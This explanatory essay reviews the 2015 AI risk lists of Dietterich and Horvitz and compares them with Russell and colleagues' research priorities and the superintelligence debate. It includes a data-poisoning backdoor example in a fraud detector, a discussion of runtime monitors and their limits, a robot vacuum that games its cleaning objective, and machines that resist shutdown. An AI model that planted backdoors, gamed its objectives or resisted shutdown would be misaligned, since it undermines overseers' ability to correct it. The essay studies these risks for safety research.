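# The 2015 AI risk lists from mainstream computer science: bugs, cyberattacks, misread goals, shared control and economic effects

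## The debate of 2014 and 2015 and how the list was written

In 2015 the computer scientists Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz published two short texts on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Dietterich, a professor at Oregon State University, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the oldest scientific society in the field. Horvitz, a former president, directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, Washington. They listed three main risks in a January post, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, and five in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, a three-page opinion piece in the October issue of the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. The five were bugs, cyberattacks, instructions that a machine takes too literally (the "Sorcerer's Apprentice"), the handover of control between people and machines, and the effects of automation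 on jobs and wealth. They judged the risk of losing control of machine intelligence to be "very small and far in the future".

Dietterich and Horvitz were answering people who had spent the previous year warning that AI might end humanity. The two sides disagreed largely about where to start. Dietterich and Horvitz held the reliability-first view, that researchers working on AI risk should begin with the failures of systems in use or soon to be used. Those who held the catastrophe-first view thought researchers should begin with the worst outcomes and reason back to their possible causes.

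### The terms

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. An intelligence explosion would happen if machines designed more capable machines, with each generation speeding up the next. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about the idea in 1965, and Dietterich and Horvitz also call it an "intelligence chain reaction". A superintelligence could in principle arrive without an explosion, after decades of slow refinement, so doubts about the explosion are not enough to rule out superintelligence.

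Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. This risk, too, depends less on superintelligence than it seems to. In the October paper, Dietterich and Horvitz imagine an autonomous system with access to large weapons systems or major portions of the world's financial markets, and write that it "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

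A decomposition divides a risk into parts, which can be kinds of harm or the steps that must all happen before the harm occurs: someone builds a capable enough machine, its aims differ from those of its makers, and nobody manages to stop it. With steps, one can estimate how likely each is, given the ones before it, and multiply. A list of kinds of harm, such as the October list, doesn't allow this calculation, so its writers have to defend the order of the items in some other way.

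### The alarm of 2014 and the replies

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that a superintelligent machine could escape its makers' control and threaten human survival. Two much more famous people then gave similar warnings. In October the entrepreneur Elon Musk compared AI research to "summoning the demon". City A.M.'s *There is nothing to fear from the rise of artificial intelligence* later reported the remark alongside Horvitz's reply. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

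Horvitz answered in January 2015. Asked about the prospect of losing control of some machine intelligences, he said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen," because people would be "very proactive" about how they used AI systems, according to BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*. His forecast relies on people taking precautions, so it is compatible with thinking that a careless field would be in trouble. Bill Gates, a founder of Horvitz's company, disagreed within days. BBC's *Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat* quoted him as saying he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence".

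Other academics were blunter than Horvitz. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, called enslavement or destruction by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction". Polhemus (2015) reports in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* that Littman tested the idea of runaway intelligence against the growth of computing power and the difficulty of the computational problems involved in human intelligence.

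### Where the list came from

Most of the list predates the alarm of 2014 and 2015. In 2008 Horvitz, as AAAI president, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including Dietterich. They talked for several months by email and phone, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had debated the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1975. The chairs liked the symbolism but thought the comparison was limited, because the biologists had met during a moratorium on their own fast-moving research, while AI researchers openly described their progress as somewhat disappointing.

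Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup considering these questions suggested that researchers tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and shift attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". It also saw value in more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do.

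This is thin evidence about the intelligence explosion itself. The chairs recorded what a group of eminent researchers thought. The subgroup wanted to share the "rationale" for its comfort, but the interim report doesn't include it. Some panelists asked for research to define "intelligence explosion" better, which suggests that the panel doubted something it had not yet clearly defined. Dietterich discussed AI safety with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in April 2014. According to GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he called the panel's meeting interesting but short of concrete results.

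The panel's work on nearer-term problems lasted better. A subgroup on shorter-term challenges had discussed "fluid transitions between automated reasoning and human control", which is essentially the later list's fourth class, shared control. Dietterich's conversation with GiveWell, months before Musk and Hawking spoke up, covered more of the list: coding errors that make robots dangerous, intelligent malware, machines that must recognise when to consult a human operator, and the loss of middle-management jobs. He did not rule out a chain reaction of self-improvement, but saw no evidence that one was likely.

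Meanwhile, Horvitz took a proposal for a hundred-year programme of study to Stanford University in early 2014, and the university accepted it in June. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence launched that December, with a new assessment of the field due about every five years (Grosz and Stone, 2018, *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*). Horvitz's framing memo, *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), set out eighteen topics, from privacy and warfare to the philosophy of mind. The October paper clearly drew on some of its passages. Under "Collaborations with machines", for instance, Horvitz cites China Airlines flight 006 as a case of trouble when control passes between automation and people, and the October paper cites the same flight in a footnote.

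"Loss of control of AI systems" is also among the eighteen. Horvitz asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about, and what research would help people understand a dangerous superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. He left these questions open, but he wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and he expected the harm from delays in putting useful AI to work to keep outweighing the concerns that some had voiced about it.

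The October 2015 paper covers misuse, meaning harm that a person causes deliberately with an AI system, less than these earlier documents did. In 2009 the panel worried about criminals and hostile governments that might use AI for attacks, and Horvitz's memo has separate entries for criminal uses, warfare and the manipulation of voters. The October paper's cyberattack class is about attacks on AI systems. In March 2015, however, Dietterich was still describing people who attack computers with the help of AI as a real threat, according to *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015).

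### The open letter

By the start of 2015, the panel's record of the mood among researchers was out of date. On 4 January Selman spoke at a closed conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in a session on whether the intelligence explosion was science or fiction. The other speakers were Bostrom, Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, according to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that in 2009 the panel had felt "no high urgency" and had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, he saw a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers".

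Selman's main explanation was that machine perception had finally begun to work. For decades, researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that something else would supply visual and audio input, and that input was now available. He also pointed to deep neural networks, whose success few had predicted, and to commercial investment on a scale new to the field. Selman offered no survey, so "a good fraction" is only his impression, but it carries some weight because he had chaired the panel whose scepticism he was now qualifying. He added that researchers had reached no consensus on what to do.

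Horvitz helped organise the conference and Dietterich sat on one of its panels. Both also signed the open letter that its organisers published that month, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The AI researcher Stuart Russell's name comes first, followed by Dietterich's, Horvitz's and Selman's. Musk, Hawking, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had long argued that superintelligence could be fatal, appear further down. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed the text. So in January 2015 the alarmed and the calm did not divide neatly into outsiders and computer scientists, although the October paper still describes the worried as "mostly from outside of computer science".

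The letter was easy to agree with because it contained little that anyone would oppose. Its central demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and its proposal was for research to that end, without a ranking of the dangers. A longer document of the same title contained the details. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) reissued that document in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* and thanked Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman, among many others, for their feedback. The document's short-term half matches the October list almost item for item.

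| Class in the October paper | Nearest heading in the research priorities | Status in the January post |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | Verification: proving that a system has the formal properties its designers wanted | Counted |
| Cyberattacks | Security: preventing manipulation by unauthorised parties | Counted |
| Sorcerer's Apprentice | Validity: making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not still behave badly | Counted |
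| Shared autonomy | Control: keeping meaningful human control once a system is running | Described, but not counted |
| Socioeconomic impacts | Optimizing AI's economic impact | Not counted |

Dietterich and Horvitz do not cite the document in their October article, and the similarities may only mean that everyone was drawing on the same ideas. The two texts diverge in the document's long-term half, where Russell and colleagues go through verification, validity, security and control a second time, for machines that outperform people at most cognitive tasks. They argue that a non-negligible chance of such machines is enough to justify a modest investment in research, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

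### From three risks to five

The January post appeared on the Computing Community Consortium's blog on 26 January, during AAAI's winter meeting in Austin, Texas. Someone soon posted a long excerpt on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about superintelligence write, and a quarrel followed. The excerpt ended just after the post's most dismissive sentence, which said that doomsday scenarios belong "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". A commenter objected that it broke off mid-paragraph and supplied the rest, in which Dietterich and Horvitz say that a great deal of work remains and call for funding. The poster added the missing text and removed the headline, so the thread is now titled *(misleading title removed)*. But he stood by his complaint, pointing out that Dietterich and Horvitz had written the sentence and had not engaged with the idea that superintelligence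 makes control a qualitatively harder problem.

Both were partly right. The shortened quotation did hide how much safety work the two authors wanted. But that work concerned programming errors, cyberattacks and the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem of misread goals, so the longer quotation doesn't refute the poster's complaint about superintelligence.

Dietterich and Horvitz seem to have heard complaints of this kind before writing the October paper, though nothing shows that they had read this one. They replace the science-fiction sentence with an argument that the limits computational complexity sets on learning and reasoning are a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. They concede that no one has done in-depth formal work on the possibility. They ask computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control "via any pathway", and want deeper study of "even temporary losses of control".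 They write that if researchers find a significant risk, they must develop safety practices to neutralise or reduce it.

Smaller edits follow the same pattern. In January they asked whether a self-driving car, told to reach the airport as quickly as possible, would do 300 mph "while running over pedestrians". In the October version, the car drives at 125 mph and puts pedestrians and other drivers at risk, which is closer to something a real car might do. In January they also treated fears of out-of-control superintelligence in general as cases of people failing to instruct a machine correctly, but in October they said this only of "many" such scenarios.

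The January text was stricter about safe behaviour than the October one. In January, Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that people must not put AI in control of potentially dangerous systems without a high degree of assurance that it will behave safely. In October they set a similar condition only for cyberattacks, writing that people must be confident AI can survive them before it takes over high-stakes decisions. For safe behaviour in general, they wrote only that "we must work to ensure" it.

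Dietterich's other statements from the period suggest that none of this reflected a change of mind about superintelligence. Stauth reports that in March he still considered machines that become self-aware and try to exterminate humans to be more science fiction than fact. In the video that accompanied the October paper, Communications of the ACM's *Rise of Concerns about AI*, he made fun of the idea that enough "smartonium" in one place would set off a chain reaction. That is, if anything, a firmer position than the one he had given GiveWell eighteen months earlier. The request for research on loss of control was not new, since Horvitz had put the same questions in his memo before the January post was written.

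## The five classes of risk in the October 2015 paper

Dietterich and Horvitz give most of the five classes only a paragraph or two in their *Communications of the ACM* article, and several of the mechanisms get no more than a sentence. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's research priorities document, published in *AI Magazine* that winter, is more technical. It helps explain the October list and also offers an alternative to it.

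### Bugs

The October paper starts with programming errors. Faults in ordinary software have already caused deaths and very large losses, but careful testing has made the software in autopilots and spacecraft highly reliable. Dietterich and Horvitz want the same practices for AI. They think this is difficult because many AI systems learn their behaviour from data and work in places where designers can't foresee every situation.

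Engineers can sometimes prove that an ordinary program is correct. Russell and colleagues mention seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers checked mathematically against a formal description of what it should do. Such a proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For an operating system, φ describes a computer, which is fixed and well known. For a household robot, φ would have to describe a kitchen with people in it, and nobody has a full description of that. Engineers can instead prove that the robot acts correctly given the information it has, but this doesn't show that the information is sufficient.

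Learning makes the proof harder still. An engineer can read the rule that decides when a car brakes in a conventional program, but no line of code contains that rule in a trained neural network, whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers adjusted during training. The engineer could prove that the training code is correct and still know little about how the trained network will behave. Statistical learning theory offers a kind of guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system will be wrong in no more than a fraction ε of cases. Russell and colleagues point out that this guarantee mostly covers unrealistically simple settings, and that even there it takes far too many examples to mean much.

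The simplest textbook version shows why. Suppose a learner chooses from N possible rules and finds one that fits all of its training examples. The guarantee then holds if the number of examples, m, satisfies

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A small network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln N is about 22 million. To be 99% sure of an error rate below one in a thousand, its developers would need about 22 billion examples. Networks often do well with far fewer, but then the theorem can't help certify them. The theorem also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the training examples, so it doesn't guarantee that a car trained in southern California will drive safely in snow.

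This is also why unforeseen inputs cause failures. The training examples determine a system's behaviour only in situations like the ones they cover. In other situations the system still produces an output, often with no sign that it is a guess. In the Communications of the ACM video, Dietterich gives the example of a medical system whose patient has a new disease, and calls robustness to such "unknown unknowns" the big challenge.

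The October paper's remedy is a monitor, a second process that watches the system while it runs. It checks the system's actions against the "core intentions of the designer" and steps in or raises an alarm if something is wrong. Dietterich and Horvitz cite research on runtime verification, including a system for robots. In a simple version, engineers write a rule, such as that a robot arm must stay out of a marked area while a person is near. The monitor sits between the controller and the motors, compares each command with the rule, and blocks any command that would break it. This is much easier than a proof because the monitor has to check only the current run instead of every possible run. It works equally well on a learned controller, since it doesn't matter how the controller produced the command.

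But a monitor can only check what someone has specified, and a designer's core intentions are much harder to specify than a no-go area. It also needs a safe action to fall back on, such as freezing, which works for a robot arm but not for an aircraft. The LessWrong poster who complained about the January post in *(misleading title removed)* went further, saying that AI systems were notoriously bad at noticing when they had "lost the plot" and that useful self-monitoring in real-life situations was hopelessly out of reach. That was too sweeping for simple rules like the one about the robot arm, but it was a fair criticism of the more ambitious monitor that Dietterich and Horvitz describe, which would have to recognise whether an action fits an intention.

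### Cyberattacks

AI systems have all the weaknesses of other software, and they also give attackers new ways in. Dietterich and Horvitz name two, the training data and the "preferences and trade-offs encoded in utility models". A utility model scores possible outcomes so that the system can choose between them.

Suppose a bank trains a fraud detector on past payments labeled honest or fraudulent. If a criminal adds a few hundred fraudulent payments labeled honest, all for amounts ending in 37 cents, this may train the detector to let such payments through. The detector performs as well as before on everything else, so the bank's routine tests don't reveal anything odd. Or suppose a delivery drone uses a stored weight to balance speed against the risk of flying over crowds. An attacker who changes that weight changes what the drone does whenever the two are closely balanced. Neither attacker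 has to change the program's code, so it still matches the approved version, and any proof that it is correct still holds.

Dietterich and Horvitz suggest using machine learning to help recognise the "fingerprints" of malicious software, and using the monitors they propose for bugs to look for abnormal behaviour inside a system as well. Russell and colleagues add that security depends heavily on freedom from bugs, because attackers often get in through programming errors. They hope that more secure combinations of hardware and software could reduce flaws like Heartbleed and Bash, two serious vulnerabilities that had recently been discovered.

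These measures help more against someone who breaks in than against someone who supplies bad data through a normal channel, as the fraudster might. A monitor that learned what is normal from the same corrupted data won't detect anything unusual. This makes it hard to reach the confidence that Dietterich and Horvitz require before high-stakes use, and their October paper doesn't explain how to establish it.

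### Misread objectives

In their Communications of the ACM article, Dietterich and Horvitz describe a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport quickly but doesn't mention the law, pedestrians or anything else a human driver would take for granted. They blame the instruction and remark that the problem is not new. In the older story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, the apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't make it stop.

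A misread objective differs from a bug because the program may do exactly what its specification requires. Russell and colleagues describe this as the difference between validity ("Did I build the right system?") and verification ("Did I build the system right?"). Their example of a failure of validity is a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. This satisfies the requirement, but the requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

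A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but it would not catch this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the specification against. Russell and colleagues also note that such errors are everywhere in software verification, and that correct specifications can be harder to write than correct code. Dietterich and Horvitz were therefore right that the problem was old, but that is little reassurance if programmers have struggled with it all along.

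The October 2015 paper calls for AI systems that reason about what people intend instead of carrying out commands literally. A system should consider whether most people would judge the requested behaviour "normal" or "reasonable". One possible method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system watches what people do and infers what they want. Russell and colleagues discuss this method for more advanced machines. A system that is unsure should stop and "ask for directions", and it should always be open to feedback.

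Asking has a cost too, since a machine that checked every instruction would be useless. A simple rule captures the trade-off. Let p be the probability that the machine has understood the request, L the harm if it acts on a misunderstanding, and c the cost of interrupting someone. The machine should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose an owner tells a household robot to clear the desk, and the robot is 99% sure that some loose papers are rubbish. If throwing away papers that matter would be a thousand times worse than asking a question, the expected harm from going ahead is ten times that of asking, so the robot should ask. If it is just as sure about an empty cup, and a mistake would do almost no harm, it should go ahead without asking.

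The machine has to estimate p and L itself, and it can get both wrong. If it has badly misread a request, it may still be confident that it has understood, in which case it won't ask. L depends on how much the owner would mind the result, which may be what the machine has misjudged. Horvitz raised part of this problem in his 2014 memo, where he asked whether systems could recognise that they don't know enough to act and turn to people for help. In the October paper, Dietterich and Horvitz make this ability a requirement but don't explain how to build it.

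Testing whether most people would find a plan normal has a different weakness. Some of the plans people most want from an intelligent machine are ones nobody has thought of, and many of those will look strange at first.

### Shared autonomy

Dietterich and Horvitz introduce shared autonomy, in which control of a task passes between a person and a machine, by describing its benefits. In one example, players of the online game Foldit worked with computers to solve, in three weeks, a problem in the biology of AIDS that neither people nor computers had solved alone. The October paper calls the result the structure of the virus, but according to the title of the study it cites, the players solved the structure of a single protein, a retroviral protease. The other example is an AI system that classifies galaxies and determines when to consult human astronomers.

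Dietterich and Horvitz are worried about systems in which control has to shift quickly, whereas the gamers and astronomers didn't have to act within seconds. A person who takes over without having paid close attention won't understand the situation well enough and may decide badly. They mention airline accidents that happened when pilots took over from autopilots, such as China Airlines flight 006.

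The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated that accident, and this account comes from its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), which draws on the aircraft's flight recorder. On 19 February 1985 the Boeing 747 was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board. The autopilot was flying it at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco. After light turbulence, the automatic system advanced the throttles. Three engines responded, but the outermost engine on the right wing did not, and about a minute and a half later it stopped producing power.

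With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll that way. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot couldn't use the rudder. It could only turn the control wheel to the left, and it had to turn the wheel further as the aircraft slowed.

| Time | Control wheel | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | Nearly level, 250 knots |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | Nearly level, slowing |
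| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | Rolled 23° to the right, 225 knots |
| 10:14:50 | About 20° left; the captain disconnects the autopilot | Rolled 64° to the right, nose dropping, 221 knots |

Meanwhile, the captain ordered the flight engineer to restart the engine, which was hopeless at that height, and watched the airspeed fall. The instrument that showed the roll was right beside the airspeed indicator, but he didn't notice the roll until he disconnected the autopilot, which he did only to get the nose down faster. By then the aircraft was nearly on its side. It rolled over and dived into cloud. The captain and first officer decided that their instruments had failed, although the displays all showed the same thing. The aircraft fell about 31,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, and the captain regained control only after it came out of the cloud and he could see the horizon. Two people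 were seriously injured, and the aircraft landed safely in San Francisco with parts of its tail missing.

The investigators attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The airline's manual didn't class an engine failure at cruising height as an emergency, and on two earlier flights other crews had coped with a loss of thrust in the same engine. The investigators also considered fatigue, since it was after two in the morning in Taipei, but thought the evidence pointed to distraction and over-reliance on the autopilot.

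The case supports the October paper's point about handovers, with the qualification that the captain wasn't inattentive in any ordinary sense. He was concentrating hard on one dial, and the autopilot's corrections hid the growing imbalance from him. If he had been flying by hand, as his training recommended, he would have felt himself turning the wheel further and further to keep the wings level. The NTSB also cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automatic systems and need time to work out what is going on before they can take control. The captain of Flight 006 had almost no time, because he took over when the aircraft was already close to going out of control.

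Dietterich and Horvitz suggest that AI could anticipate when a person will have to take over, and give that person the critical information. On flight 006, that information was available. The autopilot reached the limit of its control while the wings were still nearly level, 67 seconds before the captain disconnected it. A warning at that moment might well have saved him, but it would have required only an alarm set to the position of the wheel, not AI. AI methods would be more useful where no single number marks the limit, as when a self-driving car starts to misinterpret the lanes around roadworks.

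Even a good warning may not be enough. NTSB investigators had found that crews were reluctant to switch off automatic systems that were plainly not working properly, and cited two landings in which the pilots left the automatic speed control on and ran off the end of the runway. People also take over less often as automation gets more reliable, so they are less ready when they have to. The captain of flight 006 had handled engine failures in 11 simulator sessions during his initial training, but had never had one in the air.

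### Socioeconomic effects

The October paper's last class of risk is the effect of automation on jobs and the distribution of wealth. Dietterich and Horvitz write that several lines of evidence suggest AI-based automation is at least partly responsible for the growing gap between output per head and median wages.

Output per head is an average, found by dividing a country's total output by its population. The median wage is what the worker in the middle earns. Imagine five people who each earn $40,000. One of them buys a machine that raises her income to $240,000, while the others' incomes stay the same. Average income doubles to $80,000, but the median is still $40,000. Automation can have this effect when the gains go mainly to the people who own the machines, or to the few whose skills the machines make more valuable. In the Communications of the ACM video, Dietterich asks whether a very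 small part of the population will control the AI systems and take all the financial benefit.

The gap between output per head and median wages is the weakest evidence in the October paper, because it can also widen for other reasons, such as foreign competition, weaker unions, or employers paying more in health insurance and less in wages. Dietterich and Horvitz don't set out their lines of evidence, and cite only *The Second Machine Age*, a 2014 book by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. Russell and colleagues cite the same book but are more cautious. They report disagreement about the nature of AI's economic impact and about how to tell its effects from those of other information technologies. They also question whether output per head is a suitable measure for a highly automated economy. AI may have affected wages by 2015, but the gap alone isn't enough to determine how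 much.

Dietterich and Horvitz say the answers lie in economic policies that would share the gains broadly, and they propose no technical remedy. Russell and colleagues list possible research topics, including apprenticeships, changes to taxes and the minimum wage, and a basic income. They also want forecasts of which jobs machines will take over and in what order.

The October paper classifies economic disruption somewhat inconsistently. It first lists economic disruption as one of five "near-term challenges". In the closing paragraphs, Dietterich and Horvitz say that current research is addressing the other four, then discuss economic disruption under "longer-term concerns", next to superintelligence.

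### What the list leaves out

The most obvious omission is attackers using AI of their own, a danger both authors had warned about elsewhere. In his 2014 memo, Horvitz imagined malicious software that follows people across their devices and services, draws conclusions about them, runs experiments to improve its skills, and then steals their money.

The omission matters because the remedies in the October paper don't cover this risk. A bank can protect its fraud detector perfectly and still lose money to a criminal whose own AI system writes convincing letters to the bank's customers. The bank's software works properly, and so does the criminal's, which has no bugs, interprets its instructions correctly, and is under its user's control.

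The October list also omits autonomous weapons, surveillance and political persuasion. Russell and colleagues discuss weapons, privacy and legal liability under law and ethics. They write that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, manufacturers might get 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks for the lives saved.

The table below sets both the short-term and the long-term half of their document against the October classes.

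| Heading in Russell and colleagues | Near-term problem | Problem with far more capable machines | Class in the October paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Learning systems in poorly known environments | Machines that repeatedly modify themselves | Bugs |
| Validity | A vacuum cleaner that re-cleans its own dirt | Values too broad for anyone to write out | Sorcerer's Apprentice |
| Security | Break-ins, and attackers who use AI | Containing a system that may itself be dangerous | Cyberattacks, but not attackers who use AI |
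| Control | Handovers between cars and drivers | Systems that have a reason to avoid shutdown | Shared autonomy, for handovers only |
| Economic impact | Unemployment and inequality | No separate entry | Socioeconomic effects |
| Law and ethics | Liability, weapons, privacy | No separate entry | None |

Some of the problems in the third column are harder versions of those in the second. Russell and colleagues suggest that writing out human values for a powerful machine would be like turning an entire body of law into a formula, when the law depends on people applying it with common sense. Other problems are new, such as those raised by a machine that designs its own successor. Ideally, it would first prove that the successor reasons correctly. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove its own consistency, and a similar obstacle arises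 when it tries to prove that another system of about the same power reasons correctly. Russell and colleagues say it isn't clear whether anyone can get around this.

Dietterich and Horvitz, by contrast, discuss superintelligence separately, before their list. Russell and colleagues don't estimate the chance that machines will surpass people, but they say that few researchers would confidently call it negligible. They recall that Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that eminent scientists can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not that they usually are, and plenty of AI forecasters have overestimated progress.

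The two positions are compatible in principle, since a very small risk can still justify some research. They differ more on control. In the October paper, the difficulty is that the person isn't ready to take control, while Russell and colleagues consider a machine that obstructs the person. A system that chooses whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off or given a different task, because either would leave the original task unfinished. They call a system without this tendency "corrigible" and regard designing one as an open research problem. Dietterich and Horvitz come closest to this problem when they ask that AI systems always be open to feedback, but they don't discuss why a system might resist it. An earlier warning could have helped the captain of flight 006, but it would do much less for someone trying to switch off a machine that was acting to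 stay on.

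## Why the authors put ordinary failures first

### What the October paper ranks

In their Communications of the ACM article, Dietterich and Horvitz give near-term challenges, taken together, a higher research priority than loss of control. They write that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control but "more importantly" should concentrate on the near-term challenges, which include all five classes.

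Dietterich and Horvitz don't rank the five sets of risks by severity. They introduce a first set, a second set and so on, which a reader could mistake for a ranking. But they never claim that bugs will do more harm than cyberattacks, or cyberattacks more than job losses, and they give no probabilities or estimates of damage for any of the risks.

Dietterich was more willing to name the biggest risks in interviews, but he doesn't seem to have had a fixed order in mind. In February 2015 he listed bugs, cyberattacks and user interface problems as the three biggest, according to Oregon State University's *EECS's Tom Dietterich at the Forefront of AI Dialog* (2015). In March he told Stauth, "The biggest risk is that those algorithms may not always work." In the same interview he called cyberattacks a good place to focus some of the first work, although the October list puts bugs first.

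The October paper treats economic disruption as both a near-term challenge and a longer-term concern, which makes more sense if the authors were sorting problems by who could work on them. Computer scientists already had methods for improving software, defending it, and managing handovers. Economic disruption was also near in time, but they needed economists and political scientists to deal with its effects on jobs and wealth. The narrator of the Communications of the ACM video even calls AI researchers unqualified to manage the problem.

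Deciding where to put research effort takes more than knowing which danger is biggest. Let p be the probability of some harm over a given period, H its size, and r the fraction of the risk that extra research would remove. The research is then worth roughly

p × H × r

Suppose ordinary AI failures are certain to kill 20,000 people over twenty years, and a research programme could save 2,000 lives by preventing a tenth of those deaths. Suppose also that there is a one in 10,000 chance, over the same period, of losing control of a machine that then kills all seven billion people. The expected toll is 700,000 deaths. A programme that removed 1% of that risk would save 7,000 lives on average, and one that removed 0.1% would save 700. These numbers are invented, but they show why a "very small" risk doesn't necessarily belong below ordinary failures. The ranking also depends on how much good the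 research could do, and so does much of the case for putting reliability first.

### Reliance and access

The explicit reason Dietterich and Horvitz give is that society is coming to rely on autonomous and semiautonomous systems for high-stakes decisions. In the Communications of the ACM video, Dietterich contrasts a phone assistant that gives the wrong start time for a film with a surgical robot that kills the patient. An error rate of one in a hundred would be a nuisance in the phone but intolerable in the robot. The danger can therefore grow even if AI doesn't advance, because people give software more important jobs.

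In *Beneficial AI*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, Weld separates a system's intelligence from its effectors, the means by which it acts on the world, and attributes the harm to the effectors. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes when a new automated system made four million trades. In 2003 an error in power-monitoring software led to a blackout that hit 50 million people. Neither program was clever. Weld thinks people confuse intelligence with the power to act because they tend to give smarter machines stronger effectors.

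Dietterich and Horvitz apply the same reasoning to possible catastrophes. Their examples of dangerous resources include weapons, financial markets, devices that synthesise biologically active molecules, and markets through which a program could assign tasks to people and other machines. They say a system with such access wouldn't need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks, which is probably the October paper's best argument for starting with ordinary failures.

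*Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (Bundy, 2017) gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Ronald Reagan and the physicist Edward Teller proposed in 1983. Satellites would detect Soviet missiles, and lasers would destroy them in space. The system would have had only seconds to react, so no person could have checked its decisions. Bundy, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, was one of many who argued that the most likely result was a false alarm that started a nuclear war. A moonrise and a flock of geese had already set off missile warning systems, and only the people in charge had prevented retaliation.

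The case fits the October paper well, but it is awkward for Bundy, whose abstract says that dumb machines threaten individual humans but not humanity. He later concedes that a dumb machine that could launch weapons of mass destruction would be an exception.

The passage on the danger from unintelligent systems also complicates the October ranking. If wide access and poor oversight do the damage, researchers can start on those problems without waiting for superintelligence. That would be a reason to put near-term problems first, but Dietterich and Horvitz leave readers to infer it. The passage also belongs to their discussion of loss of control, which they rank lower and call far off, even though a simple program with access to weapons could get out of control as soon as somebody gave it that access.

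Dietterich and Horvitz both seem to have counted on people not doing so. Dietterich said on American public radio in July 2015, "We will not let AI run the world," according to Oregon State University. Like Horvitz's assurance that people would be "very proactive", this is partly a statement of intent. The Strategic Defense Initiative offers some support for their expectation, since by Bundy's account the government quietly turned the plan into something saner, although the government had wanted the original plan.

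Keeping systems safe by limiting their access is harder still because, as Weld points out in his slides, some effectors can create more powerful ones. People used their hands to make tools, used those to make better tools, and eventually built nuclear weapons. A market in which a program can hire people looks like another effector of this kind. Anyone who gives a program access to such a market has to consider what else the program could obtain there.

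### Work that could start at once

Research was already under way on every class of risk except the economic one, and Dietterich and Horvitz ask industry and government to fund more of it. They don't say that this is why those problems come first, but it is a natural inference because the 2009 AAAI panel had already wanted to shift attention to "actionable" problems.

In *AI Dangers* (2017), Devdatt Dubhashi, a computer scientist at Chalmers University of Technology, and Shalom Lappin, a linguist and philosopher at the University of Gothenburg, argue that the case for existential risk from superintelligence rests largely on "mere logical possibility". Plenty of other threats are logically possible too. They argue that before people respond to a threat, they need a good estimate of the risk and a good understanding of what causes it. Superintelligence, in Dubhashi and Lappin's view, meets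 neither condition, while climate change and gene editing meet both because scientists understand them well enough to assess the threat and propose a response.

This standard is reasonable for deciding whether to make an expensive response, such as rebuilding a country's energy supply, but poor for deciding what to study, since researchers usually come to understand a hazard by studying it. Dubhashi and Lappin also apply it unevenly. They say AI is too immature for credible risk assessment, yet they call the probability of runaway superintelligence "exceedingly small", at least for the foreseeable future. If nobody can assess the risk credibly, low estimates aren't credible either.

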